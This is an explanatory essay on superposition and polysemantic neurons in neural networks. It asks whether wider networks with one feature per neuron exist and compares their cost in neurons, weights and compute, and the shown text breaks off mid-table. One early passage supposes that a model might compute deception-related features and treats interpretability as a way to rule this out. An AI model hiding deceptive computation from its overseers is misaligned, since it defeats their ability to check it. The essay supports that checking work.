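# Widening neural networks until each neuron carries one feature: existence and cost

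## The argument and the terms it depends on

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The usual function in this field is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron fires when its output is positive. The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it.

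Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a given neuron will respond to. Some neurons are easy to describe, such as the many in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves and other recognisable things. Others respond to things with no visible connection. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to explain some 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 using short descriptions written by a newer model, GPT-4. The descriptions captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases.

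A feature is a property of the input, or an intermediate result, that the network computes and uses, such as whether a text is in French or whether a bracket is still open. Researchers dispute what counts as a feature. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In a one-feature-per-neuron network, every neuron is monosemantic, and every feature the network uses has at least one neuron of its own.

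People want such networks because listing the neurons would list the features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) connect this to safety in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of this vocabulary. Someone with a complete list of features could make claims about everything a model computes, for instance that no deception-related feature takes part in a certain kind of circuit. Without the list, they could make claims only about the features they had found.

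### Two features, one neuron

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show why training might produce polysemantic neurons. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and there is room for only one neuron. The neuron outputs h = f₁ − f₂, and to keep the example simple, it can pass on negative values too. The next layer reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

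If only f₁ is present, h is 1, and if only f₂ is present, h is −1. In either case, the next layer reads both features correctly. When both are present, they cancel, h is 0, and the next layer reads both as absent. With p = 0.01, this happens on one input in 10,000. The neuron could instead represent only f₁, with f₂ always guessed to be absent, but that guess is wrong on one input in 100. The expected squared error is 2p² for sharing the neuron and p for dropping a feature. Sharing therefore has 50 times less error at p = 0.01, and it has less error whenever p is below one half.

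Now add a second neuron and give each feature its own. The error disappears, both neurons are monosemantic, and the price is one neuron.

The general phenomenon is called superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The outputs of n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a layer can hold far more than n features if their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the readings of features with overlapping directions also shift. Interference does little harm under feature sparsity, where only a few features are active on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active together and a ReLU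 can cut off small false signals. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading of h in the example above explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues observed this when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they represented all five as a pentagon. The same paper also demonstrates computation in superposition, in which a network computes more new features than it has neurons, rather than only storing features. The networks had to output the absolute values of 100 numbers, which takes 200 ReLU neurons, two per number, if neurons aren't shared. With 40 neurons and sparse enough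 inputs, they learned useful approximations in which every neuron was polysemantic.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons. Suppose two neurons carry one feature each. Rotating the representation by 45° makes one neuron carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the other (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers them fully. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the directions of features and not by the responses of neurons.

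In some parts of a network, such a rotation leaves behaviour unchanged if the adjoining weights rotate too. In a ReLU layer it changes behaviour, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons, but does not guarantee it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron ReLU network that learned to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network approximates the squares of x + y and x − y and takes the difference, so some neurons respond to both x and y when each is varied separately. This is not caused by a shortage of neurons, since there are four neurons and only two inputs. Neurons may also respond to several features because training stopped at a good but untidy solution, or because it merged features that tend to occur together.

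Extra width therefore removes crowding as a cause of polysemantic neurons but leaves other causes in place. For each neuron to carry one feature, a network needs both enough neurons and features that align with them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding and how much from the other proposed causes. The literature also uses "monosemantic" loosely. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), for example, calls a model "more monosemantic" when it shows less superposition, whether or not its features align with neurons.

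### The argument of 2022

In a section on research strategy, *Toy Models of Superposition* makes a case that polysemantic neurons are never strictly necessary. It first concedes that superposition helps, perhaps a great deal, when the number of neurons is fixed. A penalty on total neuron activity during training easily removes superposition from the paper's toy networks, but the networks then stop representing their least important features and their error rises. Removing superposition would probably hurt real language models much more, because so many of their features are very rare. The paper's example is that language models have learned about some of its authors, even though their names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

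Elhage and colleagues write that a network of n neurons in superposition likely performs as well as a significantly larger monosemantic network of kn neurons. But they add that "neurons aren't the fundamental constraint: flops are", where a flop is a single arithmetic operation. The number of neurons fixes the amount of arithmetic in the usual architectures, but it need not do so in every architecture. Where it doesn't, it is much less clear that superposition is the best use of the arithmetic.

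In the toy networks, superposition ended at fairly sharp transitions as the features became less sparse, and beyond those transitions every neuron was monosemantic. They suggest that every model may therefore have a regime with no superposition or polysemanticity at all, and that the question is largely whether getting there costs too much. They thought most of the research risk lay in making such models perform well, and little of it in making them at all.

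This is a conjecture, and the paper presents it as one, with some support from very small networks. The paper gives no value for k. The toy experiments could not easily supply one, because superposition appeared in them only when the inputs were made sparser, which changes the task and makes the errors incomparable. The remark about regimes also establishes less than it may seem to, because a network pushed out of superposition at its old width has dropped features and no longer does the same job. Doing that job again requires more neurons, and the belief that adding them works rests on a picture used throughout the paper, in which a trained network noisily simulates a larger, sparser one that has no interference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) still uses this picture, describing superposition as the idea that ordinary models approximate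 "a much larger untangled sparse network". In both papers the larger network is hypothetical.

Two separate claims are at work here, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

The existence claim is that for any capable network, some wider network with one feature per neuron does the same job. "The same job" can mean giving the same outputs or only scoring as well, and the first is harder to satisfy. The extra width is essential because, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, the pigeonhole principle rules out a neuron for each feature when features outnumber neurons. Splitting a shared neuron in two is not enough. If its input has a part a from one feature and a part b from another, ReLU(a + b) generally differs from ReLU(a) + ReLU(b); with a = 1 and b = −1, the results are 0 and 1. A method that splits neurons has to deal with this difference.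 *DUNE* (2026), a recent attempt on trained networks, replaces a polysemantic neuron with several subunits, one per concept, and divides the incoming weights among them, aiming to leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

The efficiency claim is that the wider network performs its task at an acceptable cost. This could be false even if the existence claim is true. One-feature-per-neuron networks would then be too expensive to deploy but still useful for research. Elhage and colleagues note that even a poorly performing one could show researchers what the features are, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

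### Four budgets

Testing the efficiency claim requires comparing the two networks at matched compute, which means giving both the same budget. Four kinds of budget are in use, and the result depends heavily on which one is matched. Shi and colleagues ask anyone who claims that superposition is efficient to name the resource it saves.

The differences can be seen in a small layer with 10 inputs, 4 neurons and 10 outputs, which handles 8 features, two per neuron. Each neuron has 10 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, so the layer has 80 weights. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that multiplying a matrix by a vector takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so one pass through the layer takes 160 operations. Doubling the width to 8 neurons allows each feature to have its own neuron.

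| Budget | What it counts | 4 shared neurons | 8 dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | units in the layer | 4 | 8 |
| Nonzero weights | connections actually used | 80 | 80 to 160 |
| Dense compute | operations on whole matrices, zeros included | 160 | 320 |
| Active compute | operations for neurons that fire, with one feature present | 40 | 40 |

On a budget of neurons the dedicated layer loses by construction.

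The number of nonzero weights depends on the wiring. If all 8 neurons connect to everything, the number doubles from 80 to 160. If each old neuron's weights are divided between its two successors, it stays at 80. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) split neurons in real networks this way in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. In their smallest example, they turned 8 neurons connected to 32 inputs into 16, divided each neuron's incoming weights between its two successors, and deleted the smallest weights until the total returned to its original value. Such a split may not leave each feature with the connections it needs.

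Doubling the number of neurons in a layer doubles its dense compute however few connections they have, because the matrices still include the missing connections as zeros. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the transformer, the standard design for language models. In larger models, the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the neurons, take over 80% of the arithmetic, so doubling their width would multiply the total by at least 1.8. Compute grows faster in a plain stack of layers, because doubling two neighbouring layers quadruples the size of the matrix between them.

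Current hardware makes it hard to skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues trained language models in which they could raise the width while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. These models needed 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because training was inefficient and partly because of the chips. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion in its other units, and weights with scattered zeros are poorly suited to the faster units.

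Active compute is the budget most favourable to dedicated neurons. In the example, a single feature makes one neuron fire in either layer, which takes 40 operations. The totals differ only when two features that share a neuron in the narrow layer occur together. The wide layer then uses 80 operations and the narrow one 40, but the narrow layer suffers interference on those inputs. Elhage and colleagues made the general point that a polysemantic neuron could always be split without extra compute, except where sharing it causes interference anyway. They also mentioned preliminary comparisons in which superposition was not optimal by this measure, though it approached dedicated neurons in the limit. Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives no protocol or numbers for these comparisons.

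Elhage and colleagues called this way of counting a lower bound that is probably too optimistic, and later measurements support this. Finding out that a neuron is inactive normally requires computing its weighted sum, which is already a good part of the computation. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this by switching whole blocks of neurons on and off. Cetin and colleagues instead kept ordinary layers, trained language models in which over 99% of feed-forward activations were zero with almost no loss of performance, and wrote special GPU code to exploit the zeros. Their best speedups were 20.5% when running a model and 21.9% when training one.

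## Constructions showing that a one-feature-per-neuron network exists

A construction that converts any capable network into a wider one with one feature per neuron would prove the existence claim. Several constructions come close, but those that work on every network produce neurons that few people would want to interpret. The one that produces interpretable neurons requires a list of the features in advance.

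### One neuron per input pattern

Take a network whose inputs are n binary digits, and call the function it computes f. A lookup network for f has one neuron for every pattern a of n digits:

ReLU( (sum of xᵢ where aᵢ = 1) − (sum of xᵢ where aᵢ = 0) − (|a| − 1) )

Here |a| is the number of ones in a. For a = (1, 0, 1), the neuron is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1). If the input is a, the first sum is |a|, the second is 0, and the neuron outputs 1. Every digit that differs from a lowers the total by 1, so on any other input the total is 0 or less and the ReLU returns 0. So exactly one neuron fires on each input. If the neuron for a has outgoing weight f(a), the lookup network gives the same output as the original on all 2ⁿ inputs.

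The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) presents a version of this network with a unique "winning" neuron for each pattern. When f outputs only yes or no, half the neurons are enough. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves this by listing either the patterns where the output is yes or those where it is no, whichever are fewer.

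With 20 binary inputs, the full version needs 1,048,576 neurons. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Even at a feasible size, the lookup network would not help anyone understand the original network. Its neurons are monosemantic, since each one activates for exactly one input pattern, but a list of them is only a table of inputs and answers, which anyone could get by running the original network on every input. Two French sentences that differ by one letter activate different neurons, and no neuron represents French. The construction also requires binary inputs. With two inputs of 0.5 each, none of the four neurons activates.

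The size of a lookup network is a poor measure of how hard its function is. A lookup network needs at least 524,288 neurons to tell whether the number of ones among 20 digits is odd. The textbook solves the same problem with a chain of 19 units that compare two digits at a time, each with two hidden neurons. Some functions have no comparably small network. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) shows that a ReLU network with on the order of 2ᴮ nonzero weights can compute any yes-or-no function of B bits, and cites a 1959 lower bound which implies that a typical function needs nearly that many. Unlike a typical function, the function a trained network computes has a compact description, because the network fits on a computer. A better construction can start from that description.

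### One neuron per logic gate

Computers store each weight and activation in a fixed number of bits, so a running network turns one string of bits into another through a fixed sequence of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. Chip designers can build all of these operations from AND gates, which output 1 if both inputs are 1, and NOT gates, which swap 0 and 1. Compiling a network means replacing each operation with its gates and each gate with a neuron.

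On binary inputs, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) is an exact AND gate. NOT gates need no neurons, because a later neuron can use 1 − x in place of x if we flip the sign of one weight and adjust the constant term. The original network's ReLUs are also easy to compile into gates. In the usual format for signed numbers, one bit records whether the number is negative, so applying a ReLU means taking the AND of each of the other bits with "not negative".

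The growth is large but not explosive. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 16-bit numbers uses 256 AND gates for the pairs of digits and about 240 one-digit adders for the sums. A standard adder has nine AND gates with negated outputs, so one multiplication takes roughly 2,400 neurons. Adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes almost 300 more. The 80-weight layer from the comparison of budgets would become more than 200,000 gate neurons. A careful compiler could remove some of these because the weights are constants, but it would have to add others to carry values past layers that don't use them.

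For the existence claim, it matters that this number grows polynomially, in proportion to the number of weights and roughly with the square of the number of bits, whereas the lookup network grows exponentially. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* gives a general bound, in which a circuit of K gates on B input bits becomes a ReLU network with at most 5BK nonzero weights. In lecture slides, Shalev-Shwartz (2015) states a theorem that covers any program: if a Turing machine computes a yes-or-no function in T steps, some neural network computes it with depth of order T and size of order T². A polynomial bound can still be very large, and for a program of a billion steps this one is around 10¹⁸.

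Every neuron in a compiled network has one exact meaning, such as "the third carry digit when weight 12 multiplies input 7", but hardly any of these meanings are human concepts. If a neuron in the original network fired for both poetry and dice, the compiled network spreads its output over a row of binary neurons, many of which still switch on for both.

Whether this counts as one feature per neuron depends on what a feature is, and two of the three working definitions that Elhage and colleagues consider give different answers. If any function of the input is a feature, compiled networks and lookup networks both qualify, but so would a mixture such as "cat + car", which they consider a poorer candidate than "cat" or "car". If features must be properties that humans understand, nearly all gates fail. They hesitate over this definition too, because a model like AlphaFold, which predicts protein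 shapes, might learn a chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

They define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity means that each feature gets a neuron in some large network more or less automatically, because a property that never got one wouldn't be a feature. It remains open whether the features defined this way are enough to do everything a trained network does.

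### One neuron per known feature

Someone who already knows a network's features and the rules that connect them can build a one-feature-per-neuron network directly, by giving each feature a neuron and connecting it to the neurons for the features in its rule. For example, if one feature is present exactly when two earlier ones are, its neuron takes input from the neurons for those two.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use a network with one feature per neuron as the baseline for studying neuron sharing. The network computes the AND of every pair of m binary features. One neuron per pair, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), gives the exact answer, and they call each such neuron monosemantic because it represents a single natural feature. The same formula implements an AND gate in a compiled network, but there the inputs represent digits of numbers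 instead of features. The network needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features. Sharing neurons would require far fewer but introduce small errors.

Few tasks need the AND of every pair of inputs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a layer that computes only x₃ AND x₆, x₂ AND x₄, and x₇ AND x₉. That layer encodes each AND across several neurons, but three dedicated neurons with two incoming connections each could compute all three. In general, the dedicated network needs one neuron per rule, so a circuit with m rules at each of L successive steps needs mL neurons, plus some to carry values forward. Errors don't build up with depth, because an AND neuron whose inputs are exactly 0 or 1 outputs exactly 0 or 1. In contrast, the deep networks that Hänni and colleagues build with shared neurons need extra layers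 to correct errors.

These constructions require knowing the features and rules, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained model. Real features may also come in degrees. In small networks trained on logical formulas, Adler and colleagues found "soft" versions of AND, of the form ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), where b is a real number suited to the size of the inputs. A dedicated neuron can compute this too, but its output is harder to interpret. With b = 1 and two inputs of 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.2, which could mean that both features are weakly present or could mean nothing.

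Adler and colleagues also propose a way to find the features in the weights. They treat each layer's weight matrix as a product CD. The matrix D decodes the overlapping codes of the previous layer into a list with one entry per feature, and C encodes that list for the next layer. Grouping the C of one layer with the D of the next gives a map from one list of features to another, which looks much like a layer of a one-feature-per-neuron network. But this algebra leaves out biases and nonlinear functions, and the ReLU acts on the encoded neurons between that C and that D. So far Adler and colleagues have decoded only small networks, most of them with a single hidden layer.

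Even a complete set of features and rules would not reproduce a trained network's outputs exactly. Hänni and colleagues say a network represents a binary feature if a weighted sum of its activations comes within some small ε of the correct 0 or 1. The dedicated network computes the exact value that the trained network approximates. This is what Elhage and colleagues meant when they described trained networks as noisy simulations of larger ones.

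### Widening a trained layer

It would be far more convenient to widen a trained network without knowing its features. *Net2Net* (2015) gave a method for doing this, in order to speed up training by starting a large network from a small one. The method copies a neuron with all its incoming weights, then divides the outgoing weights by the number of copies. If a neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 becomes three neurons with outgoing weights of 1, the next layer receives the same total.

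The shares can be unequal. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes two copies with shares α and 1 − α, which also leave the function unchanged. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, derive the most general widening of this type. For each neuron in the next layer, the weights from the copies of an earlier neuron must sum to the original weight, but can otherwise take any values. This works for every activation function. They also consider adding neurons that receive no input, which works for ReLU because ReLU(0) = 0.

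None of these methods brings a neuron closer to carrying a single feature. The copies all have the incoming weights of the original, so if it fired for poetry and dice, they all do too, and neurons without input respond to nothing. Further training could in principle make the copies differ. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) adds a little noise when it widens language models, so that the copies are not identical at the start. But the method does not steer them towards separate features, and once they differ, the network is no longer guaranteed to compute the same function as before.

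For one class of smooth activation functions, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that a wider network can exactly match a narrower one only if its hidden neurons are copies of the original neurons or belong to groups whose contributions cancel out. The theorem assumes one hidden layer, inputs that cover the whole space, and a smaller network that is as narrow as possible and unique up to reordering. In their experiment, 50 networks with 10 hidden neurons each learned to imitate a network with 4. All 50 succeeded almost perfectly, and all 500 of their hidden neurons were either copies or members of cancelling groups, so the extra width produced no new features. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) uses this regularity to recover the neurons of an unknown network by training several wider imitations and keeping the neurons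 that recur across them.

That theorem excludes ReLU, but ReLU layers face a similar restriction. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) is flat on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 and rises on the other, so its output has a kink along that line. A sum of other ReLU neurons can have the same kink only if at least one of them bends along that line, and any neuron that does must weight x₁ and x₂ equally. Every equivalent layer therefore contains a neuron that mixes the two inputs. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves the general result for networks with one hidden layer and all real inputs. Apart from reordering, copying, rescaling and idle neurons, equivalent networks can differ only through the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which allows the signs of a neuron's input weights to be reversed but doesn't change their ratio. *On minimal representations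 of shallow ReLU networks* (2021) had already shown that the lines along which such a function bends are unique.

### Splitting a mixed neuron

The obvious alternative is to give each feature its own neuron and accept some change in the function. For the neuron above, the natural replacement is ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Mixed neuron | Two split neurons | Split neurons plus half an AND |
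|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is fully present and the other is absent, the mixed neuron and the split neurons give the same result. When both are fully present, the mixed neuron subtracts its threshold of 0.5 once, while the split neurons together subtract it twice. When both are weakly present, their combined signal crosses the threshold in the mixed neuron, but neither signal crosses it in its own split neuron. The split is exact only if features are fully present or absent and never occur together.

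If each neuron in a layer reads only one feature, the layer can't reproduce the mixed neuron, however many neurons it has and whatever their weights. Its output is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, so its values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the mixed neuron, the first sum is 1.5 and the second is 1.

How much this matters depends on how many features share the neuron. Two features that are each present on 1% of inputs rarely occur together. But if 100 such features share a neuron of this form and occur independently, at least two are present on about 26% of inputs, and the split gives a different value on all of those inputs.

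On binary inputs, an additional neuron removes the difference. The last column of the table adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with an outgoing weight of 0.5, which contributes only when both features are present. A theorem in *Sketching and Neural Networks* (2016) shows that one hidden layer of AND neurons can represent any polynomial in binary inputs, with one neuron per term. Every function of binary inputs is such a polynomial, so any mixed neuron on binary features has an exact replacement. The number of terms can be exponential in the number of features, but fewer are needed when few features are present together. If at most two of 100 features are ever present together, 100 single-feature neurons and 4,950 pair neurons are enough. The added neuron does not remove the difference on graded inputs, as the last row of the table shows.

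*DUNE* preserves the function on all inputs in a different way. It divides a neuron's weights and bias among subunits that have no ReLU of their own, then applies the network's original nonlinearity to the sum of their outputs. To choose the division, it collects the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and groups them by which units in the previous layer were responsible. In the example, this would produce the subunits x₁ − 0.25 and x₂ − 0.25. At (0.4, 0.4), each equals 0.15, and they sum to the correct 0.3.

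In tests on the image model DINOv2, with eight times as many subunits as neurons, a score for the coherence of each unit's strongest inputs rose from 36.2 to 64.9, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The subunits are useful for interpreting a network, but they don't provide the wider network that the existence claim needs, because the mixed neuron remains immediately after the sum. They are also active on most inputs and often negative. In the example, the subunit for x₂ is −0.25 when its feature is absent.

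### Whether removing interference is a loss

Any network that runs at finite precision has an exact wider equivalent in which every neuron has one precise meaning, and compiling the network into gates keeps the growth polynomial. This proves the existence claim if any precise meaning counts as a feature. If features must be ones that a person would recognise, the constructions prove the claim only if somebody supplies the features and their rules. Splitting the neurons of a trained layer requires less knowledge, but it generally changes the outputs.

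A changed output may still be an improvement. At (1, 1), the split lowers the value from 1.5 to 1.0. Suppose x₁ is poetry, x₂ is dice, and the next layer should receive 0.5 for each feature present. Then 1.0 is correct, the extra 0.5 was interference, and the split network is better than the original. But suppose instead the next layer contains the neuron ReLU(2h − 2), where h is the value it receives. With the mixed neuron, it outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 when only one is, so it detects the combination. After the split, h never exceeds 1 on binary inputs, so the detector never fires. Here the extra 0.5 was part of the computation. The mixed neuron has the same weights in both cases, so whether the split is an improvement depends on how later layers use the neuron's output.

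The view that trained networks are noisy simulations supports the first case. Kong and colleagues provide some evidence for it. On logical tasks, they found that splitting neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed raised accuracy, especially where many features had shared each neuron. But these tasks have known rules, and a language model may well contain both cases.

If the extra 0.5 is interference, it is a mistake to require identical outputs. An exact replacement needs neurons to reproduce the original network's errors. On binary inputs, the AND neuron in the repaired split does this. It represents "poetry and dice together", which is a precise property but not one anybody would want on a list of the model's features. Splitting a neuron shared by 100 unrelated features could add 4,950 such neurons. A wide network without them would give different outputs but could still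 score as well as the original or better, and the weaker form of the existence claim requires only that.

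## What sharing neurons saves, in neurons, weights and arithmetic

How much sharing neurons saves is easiest to judge on a task with known features, because we can compare a one-feature-per-neuron network with the best network that shares. Most of the theory uses the same task. The input has m binary features, only a few of which are active at once, and the network must output the AND of each of m′ given pairs of features. This is a crude model of how a language model might store knowledge, since many facts apply only when two conditions hold together, such as the word being "bank" and the text being about a river.

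With a dedicated neuron for each pair, the task takes m′ AND neurons. The theorems below concern how far below m′ a network can go when pairs share neurons, and how many weights this requires.

### How many bits a task needs

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds for this problem. They fixed one architecture and treated its weights as a message specifying which list to compute, without analyzing what happens inside the network.

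A list of three pairs can be in 3! = 6 orders, and each order is a different task because the same input has to switch on a different output. Two tasks can't share the same weights, because the network would behave identically on both and get one of them wrong. The six tasks therefore need six different settings of the weights, which take log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits to tell apart. For m′ pairs there are m′! orders, which take log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million pairs, log₂(m′!) is 18.5 million bits.

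A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the message fits only if n² is at least on the order of m′ log m′, so the network needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons per layer. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although the number they can store grows exponentially with n. According to Adler and Shavit, nothing before this result suggested that the number of features a network can compute had to be less than exponential.

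A weaker form of the bound holds if the network makes mistakes. Suppose it may be wrong on a share ε of the test inputs, with ε below one half. Adler and Shavit then count only tasks that differ from one another on more than 2ε of those inputs. The network's answers are closer to the intended task than to any other counted task, so the weights still identify it, as a receiver can identify a codeword in an error-correcting code after some of its symbols have changed. For a million pairs and an error rate of 10%, the bound drops from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

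The proof uses only the m′ inputs that make one of the listed ANDs true, because a network that always outputs "no" can be right on nearly all inputs with two active features. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so if the list contains a million of those pairs, such a network is right on 99.9998% of these inputs.

Picking a million pairs out of 500 billion, along with their order, takes 38.9 million bits. If the order of the network's outputs doesn't matter, picking the pairs still takes about 20 million bits. When errors are allowed, the proven bound for unordered lists is weaker, on the order of m′.

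The proof doesn't assume that neurons are shared, so its limit also applies to dedicated neurons, which come close to it. Two input addresses fully describe an AND neuron, and with a million features each address takes about 20 bits. A million AND neurons therefore take about 40 million bits, while a network that must be able to handle any ordered list needs at least 38.9 million. On this task, sharing neurons can shorten the network's description by at most about 3%.

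All of this applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list. A particular list may have a much shorter description. For example, if every feature were paired with the next one, a single sentence would describe the whole task. A trained language model also computes only one function, and nobody knows how regular that function is. Adler and Shavit sketch an extension of their argument to language models. If training on sufficiently different shufflings of a text of r words always produced clearly different models, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They don't try to prove that training has this property.

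### A network that shares its neurons

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that gets close to their lower bound. It has on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons per layer and m′ log² m′ weights, and its inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

Each input feature gets a random code, a set of about log m neurons that switch on when the feature is active. To read a feature, the network averages the neurons in its code. The average is about 1 if the feature is active and small if it isn't, because two random codes rarely share neurons. A threshold of one half therefore separates the two cases. Ignoring constant factors, a layer for a million features has about 20,000 neurons and each code has about 20, so two codes share 0.02 neurons on average.

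The computation is simplest when each feature appears in only one pair. The network gives every AND a random code too, and sends both inputs of the AND to all the neurons in that code. About 20 neurons therefore compute the same AND, each in the usual way, but each also belongs to the codes of roughly 1,000 other ANDs. The next step averages over the code, which dilutes stray activity, and gives the result a new code for the following layer. A final threshold removes the remaining noise.

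This fails for features that appear in many pairs, because each such feature adds activity to the codes of all its ANDs. The construction treats a feature as "heavy" if it appears in more than the fourth root of m′ pairs, or about 32 when m′ is a million. If both features in a pair are heavy, the construction assigns codes to the inputs instead of the outputs, and the neurons where the two codes overlap detect the AND. Pairs with one heavy feature need a third method, which includes a gate that detects when two heavy features are active. Each method has its own neurons, so the three don't interfere with one another.

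When at most two features are active, the outputs are exact, and such layers can be stacked without errors building up. With v active features, the requirements grow by a factor on the order of v · 2ᵛ · log m. For v = 10, v · 2ᵛ alone is 10,240, and the shared layer would be much wider than a layer of a million dedicated neurons. Dedicated AND neurons are exact however many features are active.

Some limit on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams observed that if a single-layer network could compute any list of ANDs with even slightly fewer than m′/log m′ neurons, and with no limit on how many features are active, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. Roughly, the conjecture is that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection much faster than by checking all pairs.

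### Why the published widths differ

Hänni and colleagues, whose all-pairs task was the earlier example of dedicated neurons, give quite different widths for shared neurons. In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages all the neurons that connect to both. Other active features cause some false firing, but if few are active, the average stays within a chosen error ε of the right answer.

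| Task | Guarantee | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of m features, each input on its own neuron | error below ε, one layer | a power of log m |
| All pairs of m features, inputs in superposition | error below ε, one layer | √m |
| Any sparse circuit with w gates per layer | right on all but a negligible share of inputs, many layers | w^(2/3) |
| Any list of m′ pairs, inputs and outputs in superposition | exact for two active features, many layers | √m′ |
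| Any list of m′ pairs | lower bound, for a fixed number of layers | at least √m′ |

The table leaves out logarithms (except in its first row) and the dependence on ε and on the number of active features. The first three rows come from Hänni and colleagues and the last two from Adler and Shavit.

The second row appears to use fewer neurons than the lower bound in the last row allows. There are about m²/2 pairs, so √m neurons is roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs, while the lower bound is the square root. The bound doesn't apply here because it comes from counting the tasks that the weights must distinguish, and for a given m there is only one all-pairs task. The small errors in the first construction don't explain the gap, since Shi and colleagues point out that an answer within less than one half of the correct 0 or 1 becomes exact after rounding. The saving is smaller than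 it looks, because a later layer that needs a particular million of these ANDs has to select them. If it may need any million, its weights have to hold the same 20 million bits.

Errors do matter in deep networks, because one layer's mistakes feed into the next. For circuits with many layers, Hänni and colleagues follow each layer of computation with one that moves slightly wrong values back towards 0 or 1. This doubles the depth and raises the width to w^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million gates per layer before the omitted factors. The corresponding figure for Adler and Shavit is 1,000. However, the width of the error-correcting construction grows only with the square of the number of active features, so it scales much better from two active features to ten. Shi and colleagues note that the construction's proof is only a sketch.

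The omitted logarithms can be enormous. In the first row of the table, log m is raised to the eighth power, and Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. The required width also grows with 1/ε². For an error of 0.2, the formula gives over 600 billion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed to give every pair its own neuron. The theorem describes how the width grows for very large m, but it provides little information about whether sharing saves neurons in networks of the sizes people build.

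### A million ANDs, priced both ways

The bounds of Adler and Shavit allow a rough comparison of what dedicated and shared neurons require, here for a million features, a list of a million pairs, and inputs with two active features. The figures for dedicated neurons are exact, but those for shared neurons leave out constant factors, which would probably make them larger.

| Budget | Dedicated neurons | Shared neurons | Effect of sharing |
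|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 times fewer |
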